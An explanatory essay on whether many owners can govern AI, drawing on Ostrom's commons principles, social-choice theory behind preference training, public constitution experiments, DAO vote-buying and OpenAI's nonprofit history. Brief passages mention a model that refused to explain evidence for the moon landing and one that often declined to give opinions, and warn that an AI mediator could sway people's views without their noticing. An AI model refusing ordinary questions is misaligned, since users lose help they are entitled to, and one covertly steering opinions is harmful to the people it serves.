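Polycentric governance has many overlapping centres of decision, each formally independent of the others. They compete, make contracts with each other, and take some of their disputes to a common authority. Ostrom and her colleagues studied it in American policing in the 1970s, when reformers wanted to merge small police departments into big ones. The best size depended on the job. The researchers found no large department that outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods, but cities were better off with only a few crime laboratories and radio services.

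By the same logic, a hospital or a town could decide how its own members use AI, while a specialised body tested every powerful model for the ability to design weapons. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose this kind of polycentric governance, treating AI as a global commons with rules on data, energy and computing power. They would also consider turning the leading AI companies into collectively owned nonprofits, or moving development to an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

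The proposal is brief and untried. It would work poorly when the centres disagree about something that affects them all. Bad policing in one town doesn't prevent good policing in the next. But if 50 countries forbid the release of a dangerous model and one allows it, anyone in the world can download it. For such decisions, one of the centres needs the power to overrule the others.

Limiting computing power would also require deciding who gets how much. Dietz and colleagues note that when governments hand out tradable permits to fish or pollute, established users often have too much influence over how the permits are divided. AI companies would probably ask for computing permits in proportion to their current use, which would protect the leaders from new competitors.

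### What the case studies show

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's principles. They drew 77 cases from the more detailed studies. For each principle, they asked whether the community met it and whether the community managed its resource successfully over the long term. Few cases had information on every principle, so the number of cases in the table varies by principle.

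| Principle | Successes where communities met it | Successes where they didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear membership | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| A say in the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors who answer to the users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
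| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| A right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Among communities with monitors who answered to the users, 96 percent succeeded, compared with 20 percent of those without such monitors. Nested layers have the weakest support, and are the only principle whose link with success is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. This makes Ostrom's work harder to apply to AI, because governing a worldwide technology would depend on nesting more than governing a village forest does.

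These figures can't show that the rules caused the success. Sometimes the outcome affects the rules instead. In a study of 95 community forests in India, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villages hired guards when their forests were already in trouble. A third factor could also produce both good rules and good management. Some of Ostrom's critics think her successful groups did well because their members depended on one another. That dependence would make it easier to agree on penalties, but the members might also have looked after their shared resource without any.

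The sample may also be biased. Cox and colleagues worked at Ostrom's university and found many of their studies in the library of the research group there. To guard against favouritism, two people scored each study's overall support for the principles, and when they disagreed, the lower score counted.

### What happened when researchers introduced monitoring

Experiments are better evidence about cause. In one series of laboratory games, Ostrom and her colleagues gave eight players tokens to divide between a safe investment and a shared one that paid less as people put more into it. Players who couldn't talk to each other overused the shared investment even more than standard theory predicted. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own fines earned about 90 percent of the maximum possible. However, the groups that made this choice may have been more cooperative from the start.

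Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 400 communities to receive help with monitoring and comparing them with 347 others. The coordinated trials covered forests, groundwater and urban waterways in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. In most places, the organisers trained and paid local people to check the resource for about a year and report to their neighbours.

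Monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource, and people became somewhat more satisfied and better informed. Purohit, in a research brief of the same title, adds that the effect was largest where overuse was worst. With monitoring, people's willingness to protect the resource rose in Liberia but fell in Peru.

Because the assignment was random, monitoring very probably caused the average improvement. But the trials tested only one of the eight principles, so they provide little evidence about what all eight would do together. They also lasted about a year, which is too short to show whether the benefits would reach the next generation.

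The Ugandan trial suggests a further problem. Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink (2021), in *Can community monitoring save the commons?*, studied 110 villages that already met most of Ostrom's principles at least partly, including clear boundaries, graduated penalties and ways to settle conflicts. The villages lacked monitors who answered to the villagers, the feature with the best record in the case studies. If the principles worked like parts of a machine, adding the missing part should have helped a lot.

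Monitoring did not reduce forest use overall. Satellite images suggest that it saved about 450 square metres of forest per village in patrolled areas, though this estimate is statistically weak. In areas with less monitoring or none, each village lost about 12,600 square metres more than it otherwise would have, 28 times the amount saved. Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude that at least part of this loss occurred because villagers who feared punishment cut trees elsewhere.

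AI could have the same problem on a larger scale. A country that inspects its data centres strictly might push risky projects abroad, and a company that watches its customers closely might push the worst of them towards open-weight models. In both cases, the well-governed group's record would look excellent while the danger grew elsewhere.

### Is AI enough like a pasture?

Dietz and colleagues list five conditions that make a commons easier to govern. AI meets them only in part.

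| Condition | Does AI meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| People can cheaply observe the resource and its use | Partly. Giant data centres are hard to hide, but anyone can run a copied model in private. |
| Change is moderate | No. Leading models give way to better ones within months. |
| Users meet face to face and trust one another | Not when there are millions of users. A few developers might manage it. |
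| The group can cheaply keep outsiders out | Yes, if the model stays on its owner's computers. No, once someone publishes the parameters. |
| Users support monitoring and enforcement | Uncertain. Users get the benefits, while many of the people harmed may not be users. |

Participation in the monitoring trials was high in five of the six countries but low in Brazil, where 80 communities were supposed to monitor their groundwater. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that communities were less likely to take part where coordination was difficult. Groundwater is also hard to measure, and private use of a downloaded model is even harder to observe.

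AI's speed is a bigger difference. Farmers can adjust a canal's rules over many harvests, and the canal stays roughly the same while they learn. A group that spent a year agreeing on safeguards for one AI model might finish after most of its members had moved on to another. O'Neill and colleagues count AI's fast pace among the reasons it suits polycentric governance. Many centres can try different rules at once and copy the ones that work, but they need time to find out which ones do.

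AI also differs from grass because a million people can run copies of a model without leaving any less for others. But developers can use up safety, which everyone shares. A developer that hurries keeps most of the reward while spreading the risk over the whole world, just as Hardin's herder keeps the milk while all the herders share the damage to the pasture. Ostrom's principles therefore fit rules about the pace of development better than rules about who owns a particular model.

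In that case, the developers of the strongest models are the group that most needs rules, and there are few enough of them to meet in one room and inspect each other's data centres. This makes Ostrom's work easier to apply to AI, but it weakens the claim that the number of owners matters little. Good rules can in principle make a large group safe, but they are much easier to monitor and enforce in a small one.

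Rules that suit the developers can still be bad for everyone else. Farmers who take too much water mainly hurt other farmers on the same canal, so the group has good reason to stop them. AI developers, by contrast, could follow all their own rules and still put billions of outsiders at risk. Those outsiders would need seats in the group to have a say in the rules, as Ostrom's third principle requires.

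Future people can't sit on governing bodies, but natural commons have often served them well. Some communities in New Mexico still share water under agreements that local courts reached more than a century ago. The farmers of that time did not have to care much about the 21st century, because the rules that kept the canals working for them did the same for their descendants. Safety rules for AI would protect future people in the same way from any disaster that also threatens the living. They would do much less to prevent a choice that suits everyone alive but causes harm in 200 years.

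### Handling scale with layers

Advocates of Ostrom's approach propose nested institutions to deal with the problem of scale. Small groups would handle what they can see, and larger bodies would handle effects that spill over to other groups. In *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management*, Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009) found that community management of fisheries can suffer when those larger bodies are missing.

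The upper layers also need the lower ones. Before Canada's northern cod fishery collapsed, government scientists believed the stock was recovering, and the government let more boats in. Inshore fishers were catching smaller and smaller fish and doubted the official figures, but the scientists ignored them. An AI regulator that relied on developers' average test scores and ignored users who saw a model misbehave could make a similar mistake.

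The best example of global success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to cut their use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty set limits for each country, and national governments applied them to their own industries. Before 1987, atmospheric concentrations of the main ozone-destroying chemicals were rising faster than those of carbon dioxide. The rise had slowed by the early 1990s and then levelled off. Efforts to limit carbon dioxide still had no visible effect when Dietz and colleagues wrote in 2003. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made it harder to escape the rules by moving production elsewhere, as the Ugandan villagers apparently did with their tree-cutting.

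Cox and colleagues think several of Ostrom's principles could plausibly work at this level, but they didn't study any large systems and remain uncertain. The Montreal Protocol shows that a layered arrangement can work worldwide, but not that one would work for AI, which resembles the ozone problem in some ways and the carbon problem in others. As with the ozone chemicals, a few companies make the essential product, in this case advanced chips, which a treaty could count and limit. But industry could replace the ozone chemicals with safer ones that did the same job. Nobody has a safer, equally useful substitute for the most powerful AI, and governments that expect it to decide wars will be as reluctant to give it up as they have been to give up oil.

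## Can many people's preferences be combined into one AI's goals?

Even with good rules about who may use a shared AI, who inspects it and what happens to people who misuse it, a community must still decide what to tell the AI to do. A single owner can just give it instructions, but a million owners must first combine their wishes into one set, a step that economists and philosophers call aggregation. Aggregation is hard because people disagree about religion, free speech and how much danger to accept in return for faster medical progress, and because people not yet born can't express a preference.

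### Votes that go in circles

Suppose three people share a chatbot and must decide how it should respond when a teenager asks whether to leave the family's religion. It could answer frankly, refer the teenager to a trusted adult, or refuse to discuss the matter.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Answer | Refer | Refuse |
| Ben | Refer | Refuse | Answer |
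| Chloe | Refuse | Answer | Refer |

Ana and Chloe prefer answering to referring, Ana and Ben prefer referring to refusing, and Ben and Chloe prefer refusing to answering. Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the group's are circular, and every option loses to another by two votes to one. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. If the group first votes between referring and refusing, referring wins and then loses to answering. If it first votes between answering and referring, answering wins and then loses to refusing.

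In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He required that the group prefer A to B whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of A and B depend only on how people rank those two, not on their opinion of C. The only method that always meets these conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences become the group's no matter what anyone else wants.

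This is less hopeless than it sounds, because a community can give up one of the conditions. The usual choice, according to Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, is to let opinions about C affect the ranking of A and B. Many reasonable voting methods then become available, but they can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

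| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The ranked-pairs method compares the options two at a time. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the method ignores the narrowest victory, A's over B, and B wins. All three methods count every voter equally, yet each would give the AI a different instruction. Someone has to choose the method, and anyone who already knew the rankings could choose the one that made their favourite win.

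An AI that answers the same question thousands of times can also vary its answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the maximal lottery, a mixture of options that no other mixture beats on average. For these 23 voters, it would choose B about 64 percent of the time, A 27 percent and C 9 percent. This seems a fair way for a chatbot to handle a disputed question, but it is much less attractive for a decision the community makes only once, such as whether to release a model that can design viruses.

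### When a majority does net harm

Even with only two options, a majority vote on an AI's instructions can harm the group as a whole. Suppose a community of 100 votes on whether its AI should do something that would benefit 55 people by 1 unit each and harm the other 45 by 3 units each. The proposal passes by 55 votes to 45, but its total effect is 55 − 135 = −80. This can happen because votes record which option people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

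The community could ask people how much they would gain or lose. If they answered honestly, it would see the −80 and reject the proposal. But people who know that strong feelings count for more have a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks an AI's answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others think it deserves 6, so the average is 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 that person wanted.

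Using the median (the middle rating) removes this temptation, because the median stays at 6 whether the critic reports 3 or 0. But it also discards the information about strength of feeling that the community wanted. In the vote above, the median person gains 1, so the harmful proposal would still pass. Proofs from the 1970s show that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. The losers might do better to bargain, since they could pay each winner slightly more than 1 to vote no and still come out ahead.

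### The voting rule inside ordinary training

AI companies already combine people's preferences when they train a chatbot on human ratings. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to a question and pick the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. If one rater prefers a blunt answer and another a gentle one, the method treats their disagreement as random error about which answer is better.

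This procedure is in effect an election. Under the reward model, the chance that a rater prefers answer *y* to answer *z* is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))), where *r* is an answer's score. If there are plenty of comparisons and each answer can have any score, then at the best fit each answer's predicted rate of winning comparisons equals its actual rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so the scores rank the answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count would give the same ranking.

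If the 23 voters above were the raters and compared each pair equally often, training would favour C, even though only six ranked it first. The Borda count rewards answers that few people strongly object to. This protects people from answers that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates, but it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

With this method, adding a near-copy of one answer can also change which answer wins. Suppose 52 of 100 raters prefer answer X to answer Y, so X wins. Now add a paraphrase of Y that everyone finds slightly worse than the original. An answer gets one point for each answer a rater ranks below it, so X gets two points from each of its 52 supporters, or 104. Y gets one point from each of them and two from each of the other 48, or 148, so Y wins although nobody has changed their mind. Developers usually get the answers for comparison from a language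 model, which may phrase its most common answer in many ways, and this can affect the result. Researchers have found a way to give similar answers less weight, but someone must still decide which answers count as similar.

Halpern and colleagues also describe a proof that a reward model can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers it. This can happen because the model scores all answers with the same parameters, so fitting other comparisons better can make it get the unanimous one wrong. The proof does not show that this failure is common.

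The most important information lost is probably how much people care. Suppose 20 of 100 users are blind and need an answer that describes a picture in words. That answer is worth 1 to them, and the others are worth nothing. The other 80 users find the description tedious and get no value from it, but each of the other answers is worth 0.1 to them. The blind users almost always choose the description. The rest choose it about 38 percent of the time, because people choose somewhat randomly when little is at stake. The description therefore wins half its comparisons, and the data make all the answers look equally good, even though the description has an average value of 0.20 and the others only 0.08.

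This example follows the reasoning of Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, who calculate how far a trained model's average value to users can fall below the best possible. The answer depends on *β*, which measures how reliably people choose whatever is better for them. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee more than this share of the best possible average:

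(2/*β*) × (1 − e^−*β*)/(1 + e^−*β*)

Nash learning, a newer method that trains the chatbot towards a maximal lottery, achieves this guarantee. For standard training, Gölz and colleagues prove only a weaker guarantee, equal to the square of that share.

| *β* | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Share that Nash learning guarantees | Share proved for standard training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
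| 1 | 73% | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | 4% |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the better answer, however small the difference, reveals nothing about how much better it is. In practice, developers keep the trained chatbot close to the original model. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under this constraint, but the share proved for standard training no longer holds. Standard training's shortfall can grow exponentially with *β*, or without limit if the developer chooses the pairs badly.

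These are worst cases, and real users may be much better off. Developers could also collect more information. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can reveal enough about a population's preferences to pursue whatever balance between average benefit and equality the community wants. But the training method must account for which comparisons came from the same person, and standard training doesn't.

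Ordinary tests may not reveal these losses, because they average scores over everyone. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 prompts in which aims conflicted, affected people disagreed or essential facts were missing. They judged that four models handled the difficulty well in only 13.7 percent of responses. The prompts were deliberately hard, so this result is weak evidence about everyday use, but a model could do very well on average and still fail in most of these cases.

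### Asking the public to write the rules

A developer can ask people for rules instead of guessing their values from their ratings. This suits Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model judges possible answers against a written list of principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited 1,002 American adults to help write such a list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers accepted only people who had read or talked about generative AI, because others had sent in confused suggestions during a pilot.

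After removing duplicate, irrelevant and unusable statements, the organisers had 275 left. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. It then scored each statement by multiplying the proportions of the two groups that agreed with it. The organisers kept statements scoring at least 0.723, so a statement with 85 percent support in both groups would have narrowly failed. They chose this threshold so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

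*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as "a kind of rule by the majority", but it was closer to giving each group a veto. If the 55 winners and 45 losers in the earlier example had been the two groups, the harmful proposal would have scored 1 × 0 = 0 and failed. A proposal that benefited each winner by 3 and harmed each loser by 1 would also have failed, even though its total benefit would have exceeded its total harm by 120.

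The veto also protects only groups that the software finds. The smaller group had about a third of the participants. Suppose it included every member of a religious minority that made up 5 percent of all participants. If they all opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score about 0.86 and become a rule.

The process described in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* combined people's preferences largely by leaving out the ones that clashed. Participants agreed about most things, but the paper lists two statements that were excluded from the final constitution because the groups didn't agree on them. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues left it to the model to decide what to do when principles conflicted.

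Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half their ideas. The models did equally well at mathematics and language. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, though Anthropic called the difference clear but small. It also explained the evidence that the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But on political surveys, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans of every political leaning, probably because the public had asked for impartiality and the model more often declined to give an opinion.

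Anthropic has since replaced models of that generation. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, point out that Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, in its later models. Anthropic's current *Claude's Constitution* describes the company's own intentions for its models.

**Helping groups agree.** Voting on separate statements gives people little chance to change each other's minds. Google DeepMind tried to give them that chance with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that reads each participant's opinion, drafts a statement the group might accept, and revises it in response to criticism. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 participants, including a virtual citizens' assembly that matched the British population.

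Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups disagreed less after using the AI, but not after talking without a mediator. The AI was better than human mediators at presenting the majority's view, but not significantly better at including the minority's. The 56 percent preference is also only slightly above an even split. The AI's speed may matter more, since it wrote each statement in seconds.

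It is hard to know whether the groups moved closer together because they understood each other better or because the AI's wording persuaded them. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans discussed political and social questions with one of six AI models for about ten minutes on average, and their views shifted on a wide range of topics. If an AI helps people form their preferences and then combines them, it could influence the result without anyone noticing.

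In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts. It then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the AI's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political or sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed some of its rules as a result, but did not ask the participants whether the new wording matched what they meant.

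| Experiment | Who chose the participants? | Who could overrule them? | Did a trained model behave differently? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, through a survey company | Both organisations while editing the rules, and Anthropic when choosing rules for its products | Yes, slightly |
| Habermas Machine, 2024 | The researchers | Nobody needed to, because the statements had no force | Nobody trained a model to follow the statements |
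| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Unknown, because OpenAI compared people's rankings with its rules and not old models with new ones |

OpenAI had some good reasons to make the final decision itself, but this meant the public was only advising the company. OpenAI's reviewers considered dangers that participants judging one answer at a time would probably miss, such as political manipulation on a huge scale.

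*Living constitutions* (November 2026) deals more openly with disagreement. It suggests that countries building their own models should mark each rule as settled, contested or underdetermined, and keep revising the document. These labels would have preserved the dispute between liberty and the common good that the 2023 constitution left out. In simulations, the process still worked when half the citizens were acting in bad faith. But the simulations assumed that three quarters of the people deliberating on the rules had good intentions, and a real country would have to find a way to select such people. The AI would also still need a way to decide what to do when a contested question comes up.

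### One model for everyone, or one for each community

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that communities with very different values could have different AIs, just as friends who can't agree on a restaurant can eat in different places. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simple case in which half the users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way. The average value is 0.5 if everyone gets the same answer, or the same random mixture of answers, and 1 if each half gets the answer it prefers.

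Brodkey and colleagues also designed a method for training one model to treat groups differently, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group got about 93 percent of the value of the best single choice for that group, compared with about 78 percent when everyone got the same mixture. The method works best when a group's members want similar things. If they are as divided as the whole population, it guarantees no more than the best method for a single model. Small groups also require larger samples, since a developer that samples people at random needs to ask 100 times as many to learn as much about 1 percent of the population as about all of it.

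Peter and Devlin want many models for a more political reason. They argue that today's training spreads the values of a narrow and mostly Western group, and strengthens the companies that choose those values. A community that sets its own rules can also fit them to a particular use, since a chatbot that advises voters needs very different rules from a character in a video game. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that communities should be able to customise AI under many separate centres of oversight. They worry that an AI designed to help people flourish would become paternalistic if it imposed one idea of a good life on everybody.

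Coffee is an easy case because one person's cup doesn't affect another's, but rules against helping people design viruses have to be the same everywhere. Conitzer and colleagues add that a national government may need a single system for all its citizens, and that AIs with different goals might come into conflict when they interact.

Community models can also repeat the majority-harm problem by leaving local minorities worse off. Imagine two towns of 100 people. In one, 80 people want a religious AI and 20 want a secular one, and in the other the numbers are reversed. A shared model that stays neutral is worth 0 to everyone. If each town instead adopts its majority's model, 160 people gain 1 each. Suppose the 40 people in the local minorities lose 5 each, because the AI that teaches their children and answers their medical questions works against their beliefs. The total is then 160 − 200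 = −40, which is worse than the neutral model's total of 0.

Letting each person choose a model would solve the problem for most adults. It would do less for a teenager whose parents choose the AI, or an employee who has to use the company's. They would need a few protections that no community could remove, such as honest medical information and a way to ask for help in private. Someone would have to write those protections for everyone, so the problem of combining preferences would return, but on a smaller set of questions. People in the 2023 and 2025 experiments agreed about most of the basic rules, which gives some reason for optimism. Shared protections, with local and personal choice on everything else, therefore look more promising than a single model for everyone or complete local control.

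To settle whether many people's preferences can be combined into one AI's goals, researchers would need to give a community binding control over a current model and have its members decide the contested questions that earlier experiments avoided. They would train several versions of the model on the same people's views, each with a different voting method, and measure for at least a year how well each version served every group, including very small ones. If the versions behaved similarly and no group did much worse than under the developer's own rules, the answer would be yes for most practical purposes. If the versions behaved very differently, whoever chose the voting method would hold the real power.

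## Do many owners keep control in practice?

A community can use a fair voting method to find out what it wants, but the people who run the AI still have to carry out the decision. Capture happens when a small group gains real control of something that many people formally govern. It rarely requires fraud, and more often happens because the owners stop using their rights or sell them.

### Why small owners stop paying attention

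Suppose the owners of an AI company must vote on whether to replace its managers, and the right choice is worth $1,000 to each of them. Working out the right choice takes an evening. One owner's vote decides the result only if the others are tied. If each of the other *n* owners is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of a tie is about √(2/(π*n*)).

| Other owners | Chance that one vote decides | Expected gain from voting correctly instead of wrongly |
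| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8% | $80 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | $8 |
| 1 million | 0.08% | 80 cents |
| 300 million | 0.005% | 5 cents |

An evening's work might be worthwhile for $80, but hardly anyone would do it for five cents. These figures are optimistic, because most votes are not as close as a series of coin tosses would be. Some people study the question anyway, out of duty or interest, as they do before national elections.

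Uninformed voting helps large holders. If a million small owners vote at random, the two sides usually finish within about a thousand votes of each other. A large holder with another 10,000 votes, about 1 percent of the total, would win practically every time. In practice, small owners tend to abstain or follow the managers' advice, which gives the managers a similar advantage.

The stock market shows the same pattern. *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2022) found that individual American investors vote only about 32 percent of their shares. Many other savers own shares through index funds, which vote for them. *The Specter of the Giant Three* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) estimated that the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom's plan to let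 the whole world buy shares in AGI companies would probably start with a similar concentration of votes.

### When cooperatives last, and when members sell

In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann asked why investors, rather than workers, customers or suppliers, own most large companies. He answered that owners have to watch the managers, bear the risk of losses, and agree on what they want. Investors find it fairly easy to agree because nearly all of them want the company to make money. Workers may disagree about which factory to close or whose pay to raise.

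Cooperatives therefore tend to do well when their members are alike. Partners in a law firm do similar work, and dairy farmers all want a good price for milk. In the plywood cooperatives of the American Pacific Northwest, worker-owners generally received equal pay, which removed one of the main things to argue about.

Hansmann argues that ownership works best for the group that would save the most by owning, after subtracting the costs of doing so. That group isn't always investors, because people who have to deal with a company they don't own can suffer badly, like farmers who have only one possible buyer. People affected by powerful AI have an unusually good reason to want control, since no contract can protect them from an engineered plague. But they are also about as different from each other as any group of owners could be. Hansmann's account is therefore much more encouraging about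 a speech tool for one community than about a general-purpose AI owned by everyone.

Cooperatives are not especially fragile. Burdín (2014) found that worker-managed firms in Uruguay were roughly 30 percent less likely to close in a given period than conventional ones. The difference may partly reflect where people choose to set up cooperatives. Also, few cooperatives have needed anything like the capital that a leading AI company needs.

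Successful cooperatives face a different danger, because their members can vote to sell them. Suppose an AI cooperative with a million members is offered $10 billion, or $10,000 per member. Membership is worth $500 a year, and the average member expects to stay for 15 years. Staying is therefore worth $7,500 to the average member, less than the offer, so the members sell. Over a century each membership would have been worth $50,000, but most of that would have gone to later members, who had no vote on the sale.

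Something similar happened to British building societies, savings and mortgage lenders owned by their customers. The Halifax, founded in 1853, became an ordinary bank in 1997 and gave free shares to more than seven million members, who collected wealth that earlier generations had built up. None of the societies that converted in that period survived as an independent bank.

From late 1997 the Nationwide, another building society, made new members agree to give any payout to charity, so that people wouldn't join just to collect one. Italian cooperatives have long put part of their profits into reserves that members can't divide among themselves, even if the cooperative closes. Rules like these protect future members by taking away the reward for selling. They also make it harder to raise money, because investors usually want to be able to sell their share of the organisation later.

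### Votes that anyone can buy

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, are online bodies whose members vote with tradable tokens. Software records the votes and can automatically carry out some decisions, such as moving money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes DAOs as a natural starting point for thinking about community control of AI, because some have managed systems worth billions of dollars. It also reports that voter apathy is widespread and that votes are easy to buy.

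Most DAOs give one vote per token, so rich members have the most power. Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency data, reported in 2022 that in ten large DAOs less than 1 percent of token holders had 90 percent of the voting power. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) found highly concentrated votes and a surprising amount of pointless voting across 21 organisations.

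Low turnout lets a determined minority win. In July 2024, members of Compound, a cryptocurrency lending network, voted on moving about $24 million of its tokens into a fund designed by the proposal's supporters. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Compound has 10 million tokens, so turnout was about 13 percent, and less than 7 percent of the tokens were enough to win. The winners dropped the plan after other members objected publicly, which suggests that public pressure can still stop a minority when voting doesn't.

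An attacker doesn't need to own the tokens for long. In April 2022 someone borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency and used it to gain more than two thirds of the votes at Beanstalk, another financial network. The borrower approved a proposal to empty the treasury and repaid the loan within the same transaction. The attack cost Beanstalk about $182 million. Vote buying can also be routine. Holders of votes in Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, decide which trading pools receive new tokens, and outside projects openly pay them for their votes.

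Allen and colleagues describe several remedies that DAOs have tried. Under quadratic voting, a member's votes equal the square root of the member's tokens, so someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes and someone with 100 tokens gets 10. But if the larger holder secretly splits the tokens evenly across 100 accounts, those accounts get 1,000 votes in total. The method therefore needs a reliable way to tell real people apart, which anonymous networks lack. Letting members lend their votes to a representative increases participation but gives some representatives large blocs of votes. Many DAOs also have a security council that can overturn a suspicious vote, which returns control to a few trusted people.

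This record shows the risk of votes that people can buy, but it is weaker evidence about cooperatives with one vote per member. It applies to Goertzel's proposed AI network if votes there depend on wealth.

Controlling AI would also be harder than controlling a treasury. Software can move money as soon as a vote ends, but it can't make engineers train a model as the voters asked. Allen and colleagues suggest making developers deposit money that they lose unless they prove they followed the decision. But methods for proving how a developer trained a model are still far from usable on the largest models. Some AI networks are exploring DAOs in which members would vote on the network's technical settings, not on the models.

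### OpenAI's nonprofit, 2015 to 2026

Hansmann regards a nonprofit as a company without owners. It can earn money, but nobody may take the profits, so nobody gains directly by selling control. This makes a nonprofit seem a good guardian for people who can't monitor a company themselves, including people not yet born. OpenAI is the best test of that idea, because its nonprofit has a duty to humanity and the company's need for capital has grown greatly.

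| Date | What happened | What the nonprofit controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2015 | The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit and hoped for $1 billion in donations | Everything |
| April 2018 | OpenAI published its Charter, which put its duty to humanity first | Everything |
| 2019 | It created a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion | All of the subsidiary's decisions, and any future AGI |
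| November 2023 | The board fired Altman, who returned within days | The same on paper |
| December 2024 | OpenAI proposed making the nonprofit a separate charity | Under the plan, only a minority shareholder's votes |
| October 2025 | OpenAI restructured on terms set by two state attorneys general | The choice of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| June 2026 | OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing | The same |
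| September 2026 | The nonprofit added a second director with no vote on the company's board | The same |

Donations reached only about $130 million, so OpenAI needed investors. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The arrangement was meant to let investors pay for the work without deciding its purpose.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Four days after the firing, OpenAI announced his return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The employees and Microsoft had no vote on who ran OpenAI, but the company would have been worth very little without its staff and Microsoft's computers.

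The crisis was a test of control more than of safety. Stokel-Walker recounts that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The board also explained its decision badly, and the staff might have been more supportive of a well-documented decision to stop something dangerous. Even so, the directors had complete legal authority and couldn't make their decision last a week.

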